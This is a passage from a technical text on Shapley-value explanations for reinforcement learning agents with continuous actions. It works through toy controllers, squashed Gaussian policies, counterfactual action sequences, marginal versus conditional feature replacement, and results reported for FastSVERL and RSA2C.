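Beechey and colleagues do not work through an example with continuous actions, because that would require estimating how often the agent visits each state in a continuous state space. With real-valued features, the same values rarely recur exactly, so there are few or no visited states to average over. Beechey and Şimşek restrict FastSVERL to discrete actions but expect it to adapt readily to continuous ones. They name the distribution of visited states as the main challenge in continuous state spaces, so the difficulty comes from the features rather than the actions.

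Some attributions for continuous control explain the estimated value of the state rather than the action. In *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) train agents with Gaussian policies, compute Shapley values from the learned state-value function, and use those Shapley values to weight the features during further training. The state value is convenient to explain because it is a single number however many components the action has, but a feature can change it without changing the action.

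Models that predict real numbers outside reinforcement learning raise the same questions. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) advises against applying methods designed for classifiers to such models unchanged. The boundary between classes gives a classifier's explanation a natural zero point. A predicted temperature or price has no such point, so whoever computes the explanation has to choose a reference value. Unlike shares of a class score, the resulting attributions can be expressed in the unit of the output. The continuous policy game uses the agent's average action as its reference value.

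### One controller with two kinds of output

A small controller shows how much the kind of output matters. It has two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are independent and equally likely to be −1 or 1. It computes

$$u = 2x_1 + x_2$$

and the state to explain is (1, 1), where $u$ is 3. If the controller outputs $u$ directly, for example as a steering angle in degrees, its average output is 0. Knowing only $x_1$ raises the average to 2, and knowing only $x_2$ raises it to 1. Each feature adds the same amount in either order, so the Shapley values are 2 and 1.

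Now suppose the controller can only turn left or right, and turns right with probability $1/(1 + e^{-u})$, the sigmoid of $u$. This is the softmax for two actions with logits $u$ and 0. The probability of a right turn is 0.95 in state (1, 1) and 0.5 when neither feature is known. With only $x_1$ known, it is the average of 0.95 and 0.73, or 0.84. With only $x_2$ known, it is the average of 0.95 and 0.27, or 0.61. The Shapley values are therefore 0.34 for $x_1$ and 0.11 for $x_2$.

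The table adds two versions without randomness. One goes right whenever $u$ is positive. The other has a separate action, "sharp right", which it takes when $u$ is above 2.

| Explained quantity | Value at (1, 1) | Value with nothing known | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output $u$ | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Probability of right, sigmoid of $u$ | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
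| Right if $u$ > 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sharp right if $u$ > 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The formula for $u$ is the same in every row, but the credit for $x_2$ ranges from nothing to as much as $x_1$ gets. With a threshold at 0, $x_1$ alone determines the direction. With a threshold at 2, both features must be 1 for the output to pass the threshold, so they share the credit equally. When someone bins a continuous output to use a discrete method, their choice of bin edges therefore determines which features look important.

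The bins also hide differences between states. In state (1, −1), $u$ is 1, and its attributions are 2 and −1, because $x_2$ now weakens the turn. The attributions for "right if $u$ > 0" are still 0.5 and 0, as in state (1, 1). With the sigmoid, they are 0.34 and −0.11, so the attribution to $x_2$ stays negative, but the values depend on the scale of $u$. If the controller fed a tenth of $u$ into the sigmoid, the attributions in state (1, 1) would be 0.050 and 0.025, close to the 2:1 ratio for $u$ itself. With ten times $u$, they would be 0.5 and almost 0, as with the threshold.

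### Actions with several components

The continuous policy game explains one real number, so each component of an action needs its own game. For example, a nearby obstacle might contribute 8 degrees to the steering, −0.2 to the accelerator position and 0.3 to the brake position. Unlike a feature's attributions to the probabilities of discrete actions, these contributions need not sum to zero, and adding degrees to pedal positions would be meaningless.

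The sign of an attribution needs more care than in the discrete case, where a positive attribution to an action's probability always favours that action. A positive attribution to a steering angle pushes towards whichever side is defined as positive. If right is positive and the vehicle steers 10 degrees to the left, a feature with an attribution of 3 degrees works against the turn. For a robot's joint, the direction of a positive torque depends on how the engineers defined the axis, so a reader needs to know that convention to use the explanation.

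A single number per feature would be easier to read, and one way to get it is to explain the sum of all action components, as *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* does with SHAP. Its PPO agent controls up to three compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off. Summing their setpoints is reasonable because each is a fraction of the compressor's maximum and all three machines are rated at 30 kW, so the sum roughly measures the total capacity that the agent sets.

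The sum doesn't show how the compressors share the load. A feature that shifts 0.3 from one compressor to another contributes −0.3 and 0.3, which add up to zero. The compressors' current levels received small attributions in most of the configurations, and the paper's explanation is that subordinate controllers carry out the agent's setpoints. That may be right, but the attributions would also be small if the levels mainly affected which compressor does the work.

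Because Shapley values are linear, a feature's attribution to a sum of components is the sum of its separate attributions, so reporting both loses no information. This does not hold for the norm, or length, of the action vector. Suppose one feature alone determines whether the vehicle steers 10 degrees left or 10 degrees right. The length of the action is 10 in both cases, so the feature's attribution to the length is zero.

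Distances between actions have a related problem. In *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Rishav, Nath and colleagues (2025) trace an agent's action to one of several behaviours found in its training data, such as a simulated cheetah's leap forward. They train a separate model to imitate each behaviour, then choose the behaviour whose model predicts the action closest to the agent's. For continuous actions, they measure closeness by the mean squared error over the components, so the result identifies a behaviour but not the joint that made the difference.

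Such a distance also depends on the units of the components unless they are rescaled first. If removing a feature changes the steering by 3 degrees and the accelerator from 0 to 1, the squared changes are 9 and 1, and the steering dominates. In radians, the squared steering change is about 0.003, and the accelerator dominates. Dividing each component by its allowed range removes the dependence on units, but it assumes that a change across the full steering range matters as much as one across the full accelerator range.

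### Squashing and saturation

A Gaussian can produce values beyond an actuator's physical limits, so agents usually pass the sample through tanh, which compresses any number into the range from −1 to 1, and then rescale the result to those limits. *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) calls this squashed Gaussian the most common action distribution in continuous control. An explanation can target either the value before squashing or the action after it.

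In the example controller, squashing turns the output of 3 into tanh(3) = 0.995 and changes the Shapley values from 2 and 1 to 0.88 and 0.12. With a steering limit of 30 degrees, these are contributions of 26.4 and 3.5 degrees. The share of $x_2$ is small because $x_1$ alone takes the steering most of the way to its limit. The squashed values are the right ones for explaining why the wheels turned, since they have a physical unit. The unsquashed values show how far the controller is from leaving the limit, which matters for judging whether a slightly different state would have led to a different action.

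Gradients shrink too, because the chain rule multiplies them by the slope of tanh, which is $1 - \tanh^2(u)$. At $u = 3$ the slope is about 0.01, so the gradients fall from 2 and 1 to 0.020 and 0.010. Their ratio is still 2:1 because both are multiplied by the same slope, but when states are compared, the most extreme actions appear to depend very little on any feature.

Extreme actions are common. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (2021), Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues trained agents on simulated control tasks and recorded how often their actions fell in each of 11 bins across the allowed range. Gaussian policies repeatedly chose the ends of the range, which engineers call bang-bang control, particularly in tasks with walking robots and a finger that spins an object. When they replaced the Gaussian with a distribution over only the two extremes of each action component, the agents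 generally did as well as before.

Control theory offers a reason why an agent may choose only extreme actions. If the reward depends only on the state and the action enters the equations of motion linearly, the benefit of an action at any moment changes linearly with its value, so the best choice is at one end of the range. Adding a penalty proportional to the action's magnitude makes zero a third option. If the penalty is proportional to the square instead, intermediate actions are generally optimal.

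When an action component is nearly always at one of its limits, little is lost by treating it as a choice between two actions, and the probability of the upper limit is a reasonable thing to explain. This can still fail in part of a task. When a cart had to swing up a pole and balance it, the Gaussian policy used extreme actions for the swing and actions near zero for the balancing. The version with only the two extremes also balanced the pole, but it lost reward because it could not choose small forces. An explanation that recorded only the direction of the force would also miss the difference between large and small forces.

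### Features that change only the spread

In SAC, the network outputs both a mean and a standard deviation for each state. Suppose fog raises the standard deviation of the steering angle from 1 to 3 degrees but leaves the mean at 4 degrees. If fog never affects the mean and is independent of the features that do, it gets zero credit in the continuous policy game, even though it makes the vehicle steer much less steadily.

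If the agent acts without noise after training, the standard deviation has no effect on its actions, and an attribution of zero is correct. If it keeps sampling, the standard deviation needs its own attribution. It is convenient to attribute its logarithm, which the network usually outputs directly. Fog then gets ln 3 ≈ 1.1 relative to clear weather, because it triples the standard deviation. Implementations often limit this logarithm, for example to between −20 and 2, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Beyond those limits its gradient is zero, for the same reason as with saturated steering.

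A state-dependent spread makes the log-density even less suitable. If the action equals the mean, the gradient formula gains a term for the spread and loses the term for the mean:

$$\left.\frac{\partial \log \pi(a \mid s)}{\partial s_i}\right|_{a = \mu(s)} = -\frac{\partial \log \sigma(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

The attribution would give all the credit to the fog and none to the drift, even though the vehicle is steering because of the drift. Squashing the action does not change this, because the correction it adds to the log-density depends only on the action and so cancels when the state changes and the action stays fixed. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018) derives this correction.

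With squashing, however, the average action depends on the spread of the distribution before squashing as well as its mean. If that mean is 1 and there is no noise, the action is tanh(1) = 0.76. With a standard deviation of 1, the average action is only about 0.55, because tanh compresses draws above the mean more than draws below it. A feature that changes only the spread therefore also changes the average action. "Mean action" can refer to either the squashed mean (0.76 here) or the average squashed action (about 0.55), so anyone explaining a squashed policy has to specify which.

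### Components that act as switches

Some real-valued outputs control a discrete choice. An agent controlling a robot arm may output three real values for the motion of the hand and a fourth for the gripper, which opens if the value is above zero and closes otherwise. How far the fourth value is from zero has no physical effect.

When a gripper opens for any value above zero, attributing the raw value can reverse the order of importance. A feature that raises the value from 0.1 to 0.9 gets a credit of 0.8, although the gripper was already open, while one that raises it from −0.05 to 0.05 gets only 0.1, although it opened the gripper. It is better to explain the probability that the value exceeds zero. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the first change raises this probability from 0.84 to 1.00, and the second raises it from 0.31 to 0.69. Squashing the value with tanh doesn't change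 the probability, because tanh preserves the sign. Without noise, the probability can only be 0 or 1, so explaining it has the same drawbacks as explaining a hard choice.

An agent with real-valued outputs can also learn to switch abruptly. In the compressor study, the agent's response to rising demand was smooth with one compressor, but with several it jumped where the agent brought in another machine. The gradient is small on either side of a jump, whereas SHAP compares states on both sides of it. This may be why the two methods disagreed in one configuration, where SHAP ranked the level of a compressor above the first demand forecast and the gradients ranked it below. The disagreement could also come from the different samples, which were 120 states for SHAP and 800 for the gradients.

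### Why this action and not another

People often ask why an agent chose one action instead of another, such as why a vehicle steered 3 degrees and not 1. SARFA can compare the chosen action with all the others when the list of actions is finite, but a real-valued output has infinitely many alternatives, so the person asking has to specify one.

The simplest way is to name a reference action and find a state in which the agent would take it. For a linear model, Letzgus and colleagues give each feature a credit of $w_i(x_i - \tilde x_i)$, its weight times its distance from the value it has in the reference state $\tilde x$. For the example controller in state (1, 1), each possible rival output corresponds to exactly one state:

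| Why 3 and not ... | Reference state | Credit for $x_1$ | Credit for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| −1 | (−1, 1) | 4 | 0 |
| −3 | (−1, −1) | 4 | 2 |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question. The feature $x_2$ explains why the output is 3 rather than 1, but is irrelevant to why it is not −1.

The method becomes ambiguous if many states lead to the same rival action. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ could take any real value, the output would be 0 at (0, 0), (−0.5, 1) and (−0.2, 0.4), among others. These states give $x_1$ and $x_2$ credits of 2 and 1, 3 and 0, and 2.4 and 0.6, respectively. The last state is the closest to (1, 1), which is a reason to prefer it, but the closest state depends on the units of the features.

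A direction of change avoids the need for a reference state. The question becomes which features would move the action towards the rival $r$, and the log-density is useful here after all. For an action with several components and fixed standard deviations, the gradient of the rival's log-density is

$$\sum_j \frac{r_j - \mu_j(s)}{\sigma_j^2}\,\frac{\partial \mu_j(s)}{\partial s_i}$$

The factor that is zero for the agent's own mean action now measures how far each component is from the rival action, divided by the variance. Suppose the vehicle steers 4 degrees with a standard deviation of 1, and brakes at 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The rival action is to steer 6 degrees and brake at 0.3. If each extra metre to the car ahead adds 0.1 degrees of steering and reduces braking by 0.05, the score for that distance is 2 × 0.1 + (−20) × (−0.05) = 1.2. A larger gap would move the agent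 towards the rival action, mostly by reducing the braking. Dividing by the variance puts degrees and brake positions on a common scale, but that scale comes from the agent's exploration noise and may not match what a person considers a large change.

### Counterfactual action sequences

Another approach is to search for the rival instead of asking a person to name it. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Zhang and Feng, 2025) starts from a recorded sequence of states and actions and looks for a similar sequence of actions that earns a higher return from the same starting state. The two test cases are insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent chooses a dose every three minutes, and Lunar Lander, where it sets the throttle of a main engine and side boosters.

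They measure how much the new actions $a'_t$ differ from the recorded actions $a_t$ by

$$D = \sum_t \frac{|a_t - a'_t|}{|a_t| + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Differences are relative, so raising a dose from 0.05 to 0.06 units costs about as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. Changes to actions near zero become very expensive. With a $\delta$ of 0.001, for example, giving 0.01 units where the agent gave none would cost 10. In one example that covers an hour of dosing, a distance of 1.13 was enough to raise the return from 12.8 to 13.7. Spread over 20 doses, that is an average change of about 6% per dose.

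The ideal counterfactual has the smallest $D$ of all sequences with a higher return. Dong and colleagues replace this strict condition with a trade-off by maximising the new return minus $\lambda D$, where $\lambda$ sets the penalty for deviating. They also search for a policy instead of a single sequence, because the effects of actions are unknown until the agent tries them. To train the policy, they adapt TD3, a successor to DDPG that uses two Q-value networks to avoid overestimates. During training, they run the new policy from the recorded starting state and subtract $\lambda D$ from the last reward.

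One policy then provides counterfactuals for many recorded sequences. However, it chooses each action from the current state alone, without seeing the recorded actions it is supposed to stay close to. The trade-off also no longer guarantees a higher return, so whether the counterfactuals achieve one has to be measured.

Some decisions may need to stay unchanged, such as a dose that a doctor has prescribed for low glucose. Dong and colleagues protect the states where these decisions are made by removing them from the search. When the patient enters a protected state, a fixed rule chooses the actions until glucose leaves the protected range, and the new policy learns only the remaining decisions. They tested two versions of the fixed rule, one that follows the original policy and one that always takes the same action. The constant action was 0.03 units of insulin per step when glucose was below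 100 mg/dL. In Lunar Lander, it set the engine commands to zero when sideways speed was low.

The comparison method reran the original policy from the same starting state. Each method had ten attempts per test sequence and succeeded if at least one had a higher return than the recording. A second measure, limited to sequences for which improvements exist, is whether the new policy's gain in return relative to the rerun's is larger than its distance from the recording relative to the rerun's. The table shows averages over seven trials. "Several" means three patients or three strengths of gravity.

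| Measure | Setting | No protected states | Original policy in protected states | Constant action in protected states | Rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher return found | Lunar Lander, one | 81% | 65% | 31% | 61% |
| Higher return found | Lunar Lander, several | 82% | 54% | 42% | 50% |
| Better trade-off than rerun | Lunar Lander, one | 38% | 36% | 32% | n/a |
| Better trade-off than rerun | Lunar Lander, several | 94% | 72% | 63% | n/a |
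| Better trade-off than rerun | Insulin, one | 67% | 0% | 52% | n/a |
| Better trade-off than rerun | Insulin, several | 86% | 41% | 65% | n/a |

Dong and colleagues report that for insulin, all three versions found higher returns more often than the rerun. The version without protected states clearly did so in Lunar Lander too, but its trade-off in the single-gravity setting was better in only 38% of cases. The version with a constant action did worse than the rerun in both Lunar Lander settings. A summary by the first author, AIhub's *Exploring counterfactuals in continuous-action reinforcement learning* (2025), puts the success rate at "over 50–80%" of test cases, which does not match the constant-action version's 31% and 42%. It adds that the training signal is limited because the penalty for deviating arrives only at the end of a sequence, so the policy gets little information about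 which action was too different.

The test sets had only 18 sequences for insulin and 12 for Lunar Lander, so the gap between 81% and 61% is two or three landings. Given the rerun's 61%, a higher return is also weak evidence that the actions were better. The method does not reproduce the random events of the original recording, so some of the gain in any one counterfactual may be luck.

A counterfactual sequence shows which doses would have worked better, but it does not attribute the original dose to glucose, its rate of change or recent carbohydrates. A separately trained network with a different objective produces the sequence, so the sequence does not show how the original network computed its action. The counterfactual dose can still serve as a comparison when interpreting an attribution. If it is 0.04 units where the agent gave 0.05, attributing the agent's mean dose to the input features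 shows which of them pushed the dose up, away from the alternative.

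## What the agent is assumed to do when a feature is unknown

A Shapley value is based on comparing what the agent does with and without a feature, but a trained policy has no output for a state with a feature missing. Its network needs a number for every feature and processes any number as that feature's actual value. If 0 is entered for an unknown steering angle, for example, the policy acts as if the wheels pointed straight ahead.

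One option is to train a new policy for every subset of features, but Beechey and colleagues see two problems with this. Training may not converge when the agent observes only part of the state. Even if it does, the new policy solves a different problem and may not resemble the original. For example, if the original agent drives badly, a policy trained on half its features might drive better, and the difference between the two would not explain the original's decisions. Attribution methods therefore usually keep the trained network and fill in the unknown features.

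### Four ways to fill in a feature

Let $f$ be the explained quantity, $s$ the state, $C$ the set of known features and $\bar C$ the set of unknown ones. The simplest method is a placeholder, a fixed value $b$ for each unknown feature:

$$v(C) = f(s_C, b_{\bar C})$$

The placeholder can be zero, an average or a value that never occurs. Greydanus and colleagues used a variant on game screens, a blur computed from the image itself, which leaves some of the hidden information in place. Placeholders need only one run of the network per subset. But if the placeholder never appeared in training, the agent has not learned that it marks missing information.

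Marginal replacement takes the unknown features from a random state $S'$ that the agent visits, whatever the known features are, and averages over many such draws:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(s_C, S'_{\bar C})\big]$$

KernelSHAP, the regression method in the SHAP package, works this way. Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) point out in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* that this amounts to assuming the known and unknown features are independent.

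Conditional replacement averages only over visited states that share the known values:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S) \mid S_C = s_C\big]$$

Interventional replacement asks what would happen if someone set the known features to their values from outside:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(S) \mid do(S_C = s_C)\big]$$

The *do* operator comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causal inference. Setting a feature with it changes the features that feature affects but not the features that affect it, so the method needs to know which features affect which. In the version that Remman and colleagues compared with KernelSHAP on a robot arm, the user sorts the features into ordered groups, and each group may depend on the groups before it. Every feature needs a place in this order, even one with no causal link to the others.

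### Rain and a wet road

Suppose the vehicle observes whether it is raining and whether the road is wet. It rains half the time on the vehicle's routes, and the road is wet exactly when it rains. The policy's action depends only on the road: it slows the vehicle by 20 km/h if the road is wet and by 0 if it is dry, so the average reduction is 10 km/h. The state to explain is rain on a wet road.

If only the rain is known, marginal replacement takes the road condition from a random state. In half of the runs, the network then receives rain on a dry road, a state that never occurs. This policy ignores the rain, so the average stays at 10 km/h. The method therefore attributes all 10 km/h to the wet road and none to the rain.

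Conditional replacement uses only the visited states in which it rains. The road is wet in all of them, so knowing that it is raining raises the average to 20 km/h, just as knowing that the road is wet does. Each feature gets an attribution of 5 km/h, although the network never uses the rain feature.

Interventional replacement gives the same result for this policy, because making it rain also makes the road wet. The results differ for a policy that reads only the rain, because wetting the road does not make it rain.

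| Policy reads | Marginal: rain, road | Conditional: rain, road | Interventional: rain, road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the road | 0, 10 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |
| Only the rain | 10, 0 | 5, 5 | 10, 0 |

The impossible state does no harm here, but training does not guarantee this. Suppose a second network also slows the vehicle by 20 km/h on any wet road and not at all in dry weather, but would slow it by 100 km/h for rain on a dry road. Rain on a dry road never occurs, so the two networks drive identically. For the second network, however, marginal replacement gives the rain 25 km/h and the wet road −15 km/h, as if the wet road made the vehicle go faster. Conditional replacement still gives each feature 5 km/h.

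### Which replacement to use

An advantage of marginal replacement is that a feature the network never uses always gets zero. An engineer who wants to know whether a broken rain sensor would change the vehicle's speed needs that zero. The conditional value of 5 km/h would be misleading. Beechey and colleagues object that trained networks tend to use every feature at least slightly, so the guarantee rarely applies. This objection is only partly convincing, because a feature with a tiny weight will often get a tiny marginal attribution, whereas conditional replacement can give it as much credit as the feature that drives the decision.

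The main argument for conditional replacement is that it never runs the policy on an impossible state, where a change in output has no clear meaning. Its attributions depend only on what the agent does in the states it visits, so two networks that behave identically in those states get the same explanation. This suits questions about how much information a feature gives about the agent's behavior. The rain and the road predict the vehicle's speed equally well, so they get equal credit.

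In the road sign example, the two kinds of replacement give different probabilities of a right turn for the same vehicle, which reads only the arrow. When only the distance is known, marginal replacement combines 10 miles with a left-pointing arrow half the time, so the probability is 0.5, as for Agent A from the first junction. Conditional replacement uses only the first junction, because no other junction has a distance of 10 miles, so the probability is 1, as for Agent B. Beechey and colleagues use conditional replacement and therefore give direction and distance credit of 0.25 each, although they describe the distance as something the agent does not use. They accept marginal replacement as an alternative, provided that the user understands its assumptions.

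Interventional replacement is the natural choice for questions about physical causes, such as how a change in the weather would affect the vehicle's speed. Its results depend on the assumed causal order being correct. It can also create states outside the agent's experience. For example, setting the road to wet does not change the weather, so the road can be wet without rain.

### An obstacle with one open side

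The same replacements apply to both kinds of action space:

| | Discrete actions | Continuous actions |
|---|---|---|
| Explained quantity | Action probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ | Mean action $\mu(s)$ |
| Conditional replacement | $\mathbb{E}[\pi(a \mid S) \mid S_C = s_C]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\mu(S) \mid S_C = s_C]$ |
| Marginal replacement | $\mathbb{E}[\pi(a \mid s_C, S'_{\bar C})]$ | $\mathbb{E}[\mu(s_C, S'_{\bar C})]$ |

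The two columns differ only in what they average. Averaging probability distributions over a list of actions gives another distribution over the same list, whereas averaging mean actions gives a single action, which may be one the agent never takes.

The vehicle that passes an obstacle on whichever side is free shows the difference. Beechey and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows directly from their definitions. Suppose one feature gives the open side, which is left half the time and right half the time. A discrete policy always chooses the open side. When the feature is unknown, each side has a probability of 0.5, so the result is a mixture of two actions that the agent does take. A continuous policy outputs −1 to swerve left and +1 to swerve right. When the feature is unknown, its mean action is

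$$\tfrac{1}{2}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(+1) = 0,$$

which steers the vehicle straight into the obstacle and would earn a lower return than either correct swerve.

Switching between marginal, conditional and interventional replacement does not help, since all three give a mean action of 0 if the open side is independent of the other features. The problem comes from averaging the actions. The mean minimises the squared error because it lies halfway between the two swerves, but with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 10 standard deviations from each.

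If the right side is open, the feature still gets a reasonable attribution of 1 − 0 = 1, which moves the action one unit to the right of the average. The result is less reasonable when another feature determines whether the vehicle has to swerve. Suppose there is an obstacle half the time, independently of which side is open, and the vehicle drives straight when there is none. The table shows the attributions for the state with an obstacle and an open right side.

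| Explained quantity | Neither known | Only obstacle known | Only side known | Both known | Credit for obstacle | Credit for side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Probability of straight on | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Mean action | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Absolute mean action | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

For the discrete policy, the obstacle and the open side share the credit for the right turn, and the obstacle gets all the credit for not driving straight. For the mean action, the obstacle gets only a quarter of the credit. Knowing about the obstacle alone makes a swerve certain, but the left and right swerves cancel out, so the mean action stays at 0.

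A simple fix, based on the last row, is to explain the absolute value of the action as well as the action itself. The obstacle then accounts for the vehicle swerving more than usual, and the open side mostly accounts for the direction. This works for swerves that are symmetric around zero. If the vehicle instead chose between actions of 1 and 3, their average of 2 might be an action it never takes, and absolute values would not reveal this.

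A more general fix keeps the whole distribution. It averages the Gaussian distributions of the states in question into a mixture, then attributes the log-density of the chosen action under that mixture to the features. In the example, learning either feature doubles the share of states in which the vehicle swerves right, so each feature gets a credit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The amount of noise does not affect these credits as long as the peaks of the mixture do not overlap. However, the credits do not show the direction of the swerve, and the method does not work for a policy without noise, which has no density. Dividing the actions into left, straight on and right also avoids the cancellation, but makes the attributions depend on the bin edges again.

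### FastSVERL step by step

With conditional replacement, the computation needed for one exact explanation grows as $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$, the number of feature subsets times the number of states. Beechey and Şimşek tested FastSVERL mainly on Mastermind, a game in which the agent guesses a hidden code and receives clues after each guess. Their smallest version has 8 features and 53 states, or about 14,000 combinations of subset and state. The largest has 36 features and at least 2.8 × 10¹¹ states, or about 2 × 10²² combinations.

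The first of FastSVERL's two networks, the characteristic model $\hat\pi$, predicts the policy's action probabilities from partly hidden states. Over stored states, random actions and random subsets of known features, its training reduces

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(s, a \mid C)\big)^2\Big].$$

The unknown features receive a placeholder. This network is trained with the placeholder throughout, so it learns to treat it as missing information, which avoids the usual weakness of placeholders. In theory, the placeholder can be any value that never otherwise occurs, but large numbers made training unstable, so Beechey and Şimşek used values closer to the normal range.

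The second network, the Shapley model, learns the attributions from these predictions. Its training draws each subset $C$, apart from the empty and the full one, with a probability proportional to

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)}.$$

With 8 features, it draws any given single feature 20 times as often as any given set of four. The efficiency correction at the end is

$$\phi_i \approx \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\pi(a \mid s) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Big)$$

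Suppose the attributions of two features should add up to 0.5 and the Shapley model outputs 0.46 and 0. The correction raises them to 0.48 and 0.02. The total is now correct, but if the second feature contributes nothing, its attribution should have stayed at 0. After training, explaining another decision takes only one pass through the Shapley model.

### How accurate and how fast it is

In the smallest Mastermind game, where exact values are available, every model in the main test had a mean squared error below 0.01. For a probability, this bound allows a typical error of almost 0.1, which is large compared with an attribution of 0.25. The Shapley models were less accurate when they learned from an approximate characteristic model than from exact values, because the characteristic model's errors carried over.

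A second test used Hypercube, a grid world with an adjustable side length and number of dimensions. The number of training updates needed to reach an error of 0.01 grew roughly as a power of the number of states. Adding features while keeping the number of states fixed made little difference.

Exact values are infeasible to compute for the large Mastermind games, so Beechey and Şimşek checked only whether training converged. The table shows averages over 10 runs.

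| Features | States (at least) | Updates, characteristic model | Updates, Shapley model | Final loss, characteristic model | Final loss, Shapley model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 1.10 million | 0.73 million | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| 30 | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 1.29 million | 0.78 million | 0.0036 | 0.0010 |
| 36 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 1.18 million | 0.71 million | 0.0037 | 0.0019 |

The number of states grows about 6,500-fold from the first row to the last, yet the number of updates hardly changes. This seems to contradict the Hypercube result, possibly because training uses only states the agent visits. All three games have 81 possible codes, and an agent that always makes its top-rated guess plays the same game every time for a given code. In the largest version, with six guesses, it would face at most 81 × 6 = 486 different boards. The test may therefore have been much easier than one would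 expect from the number of states.

As Beechey and Şimşek point out, the final losses don't measure accuracy either. A low loss for the Shapley model means only that it fits the characteristic model, which may be wrong. In the attributions they show for one board of the largest game, the unused rows get almost no credit. For the sixth row, this is a check on accuracy. That row is always empty when the agent still has a guess to make, so it carries no information and its exact attribution is zero.

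The most promising variant drops the characteristic model. When the Shapley model requires a value for a subset of features, the variant draws one stored state with the same known features and uses the policy's probability in that state. Single draws are noisy, but the noise averages out over training. In the smallest Mastermind game, the variant halved the total training time and was as accurate as training on exact values.

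FastSVERL can also learn from states stored during training, when the agent followed older policies. It weights each stored state by how likely the final policy is to take the recorded action compared with the policy that took it. In the smallest game, this reduced the error, though not to the level reached with new data from the final policy. In a small grid world, the weights helped only after Beechey and Şimşek rescaled them to sum to 1 within each batch. Without the rescaling, the error was higher than with no weights.

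In a further experiment, the explanation models were trained alongside the agent. When they were updated once or twice per policy update, their error rose sharply while the agent was improving quickly. With 10 or 50 updates, the error stayed relatively low.

### What would change for continuous actions

FastSVERL needs a finite list of actions because it draws a random action for each training example and learns separate attributions for each action. For a continuous policy, the target would be the mean of each action component, and the random draw would be unnecessary. An arm with seven joints would need seven attributions per feature, compared with 2,187 if each joint had three discrete settings. The subset weights would stay the same, and the correction would use the difference between the mean action and its average. Components in different units would need rescaling so that the one with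 the largest numbers doesn't dominate the training loss.

The weights for older data could use ratios of probability densities, but a policy without noise has no density. Real-valued features rarely repeat exactly, so the variant without a characteristic model may find no matching stored states. If a feature can take any real value, no number is left to represent "unknown", so each feature would need an extra input that marks it as known or unknown.

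None of these changes solves the obstacle problem. A characteristic model trained to minimise the squared error of the mean action would still learn to output 0, which lies between the two swerves. It would have to predict a distribution with several peaks to represent both swerves.

### Shapley values during training

Li and colleagues' RSA2C algorithm weights features by their Shapley values during training. Its critic, which estimates the value of a state, compares each state with a set of stored states using a kernel, a function that measures similarity. The algorithm can therefore average over unknown features directly from samples, without a separate model of their distribution. The method reduces the computation for each subset of features, but the Shapley formula still sums over all subsets. There are 8 subsets for the three features of the Pendulum task and 2¹⁰⁵ for the 105 features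 of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot.

The policy uses the resulting attributions as weights $w_i$ when it compares two states:

$$\kappa(s, s') = \exp\Big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\,(s_i - s'_i)^2\Big)$$

A difference in a feature with a high attribution therefore makes two states less similar. A small minimum weight ensures that every feature still affects the similarity. The critic does not use these weights, so errors in the attributions can't affect the value estimates they are computed from.

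One version of RSA2C uses marginal replacement and the other uses conditional replacement. Li and colleagues call the marginal version "interventional", although it uses no causal model. The labels for the two versions in their abstract are the reverse of those in their equations. The choice of replacement matters in Pendulum, where two of the features are the cosine and sine of the same angle. Marginal replacement can combine a cosine of 1 with a sine of 1, which is impossible for any angle.

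In Pendulum, the average return over 10 runs was −139.8 for the marginal version and −141.9 for the conditional one, compared with −719.0 for the same architecture without Shapley weights. The gain was much smaller in BipedalWalker, a task with a two-legged robot, where the returns were 279.2 and 275.7 with the weights and 263.9 without. In Ant, all the kernel methods levelled off at around 950 to 980, while SAC reached about 3,764.

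The two versions earned similar returns in Pendulum, but their attributions differed. The marginal version often gave most of the credit to one feature, while the conditional version spread it more evenly, as it did with the rain and the wet road. Training with the weights led to higher returns in some tasks, but that doesn't establish which version describes the agent correctly.

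## Influence on the action and influence on the result

The discrete and continuous policy games attribute an agent's action to its features, whereas RSA2C attributes an estimate of the return. Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things an attribution can explain: behaviour, which is the action the agent takes; outcome, which is the average return it obtains by acting that way; and prediction, which is an estimate of that return made by the agent or an observer.

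### Outcome and prediction as games

For outcomes, the agent acts on the known features $C$ whenever it is in the state $s$ being explained, and on complete observations everywhere else. The characteristic function is its expected return from $s$:

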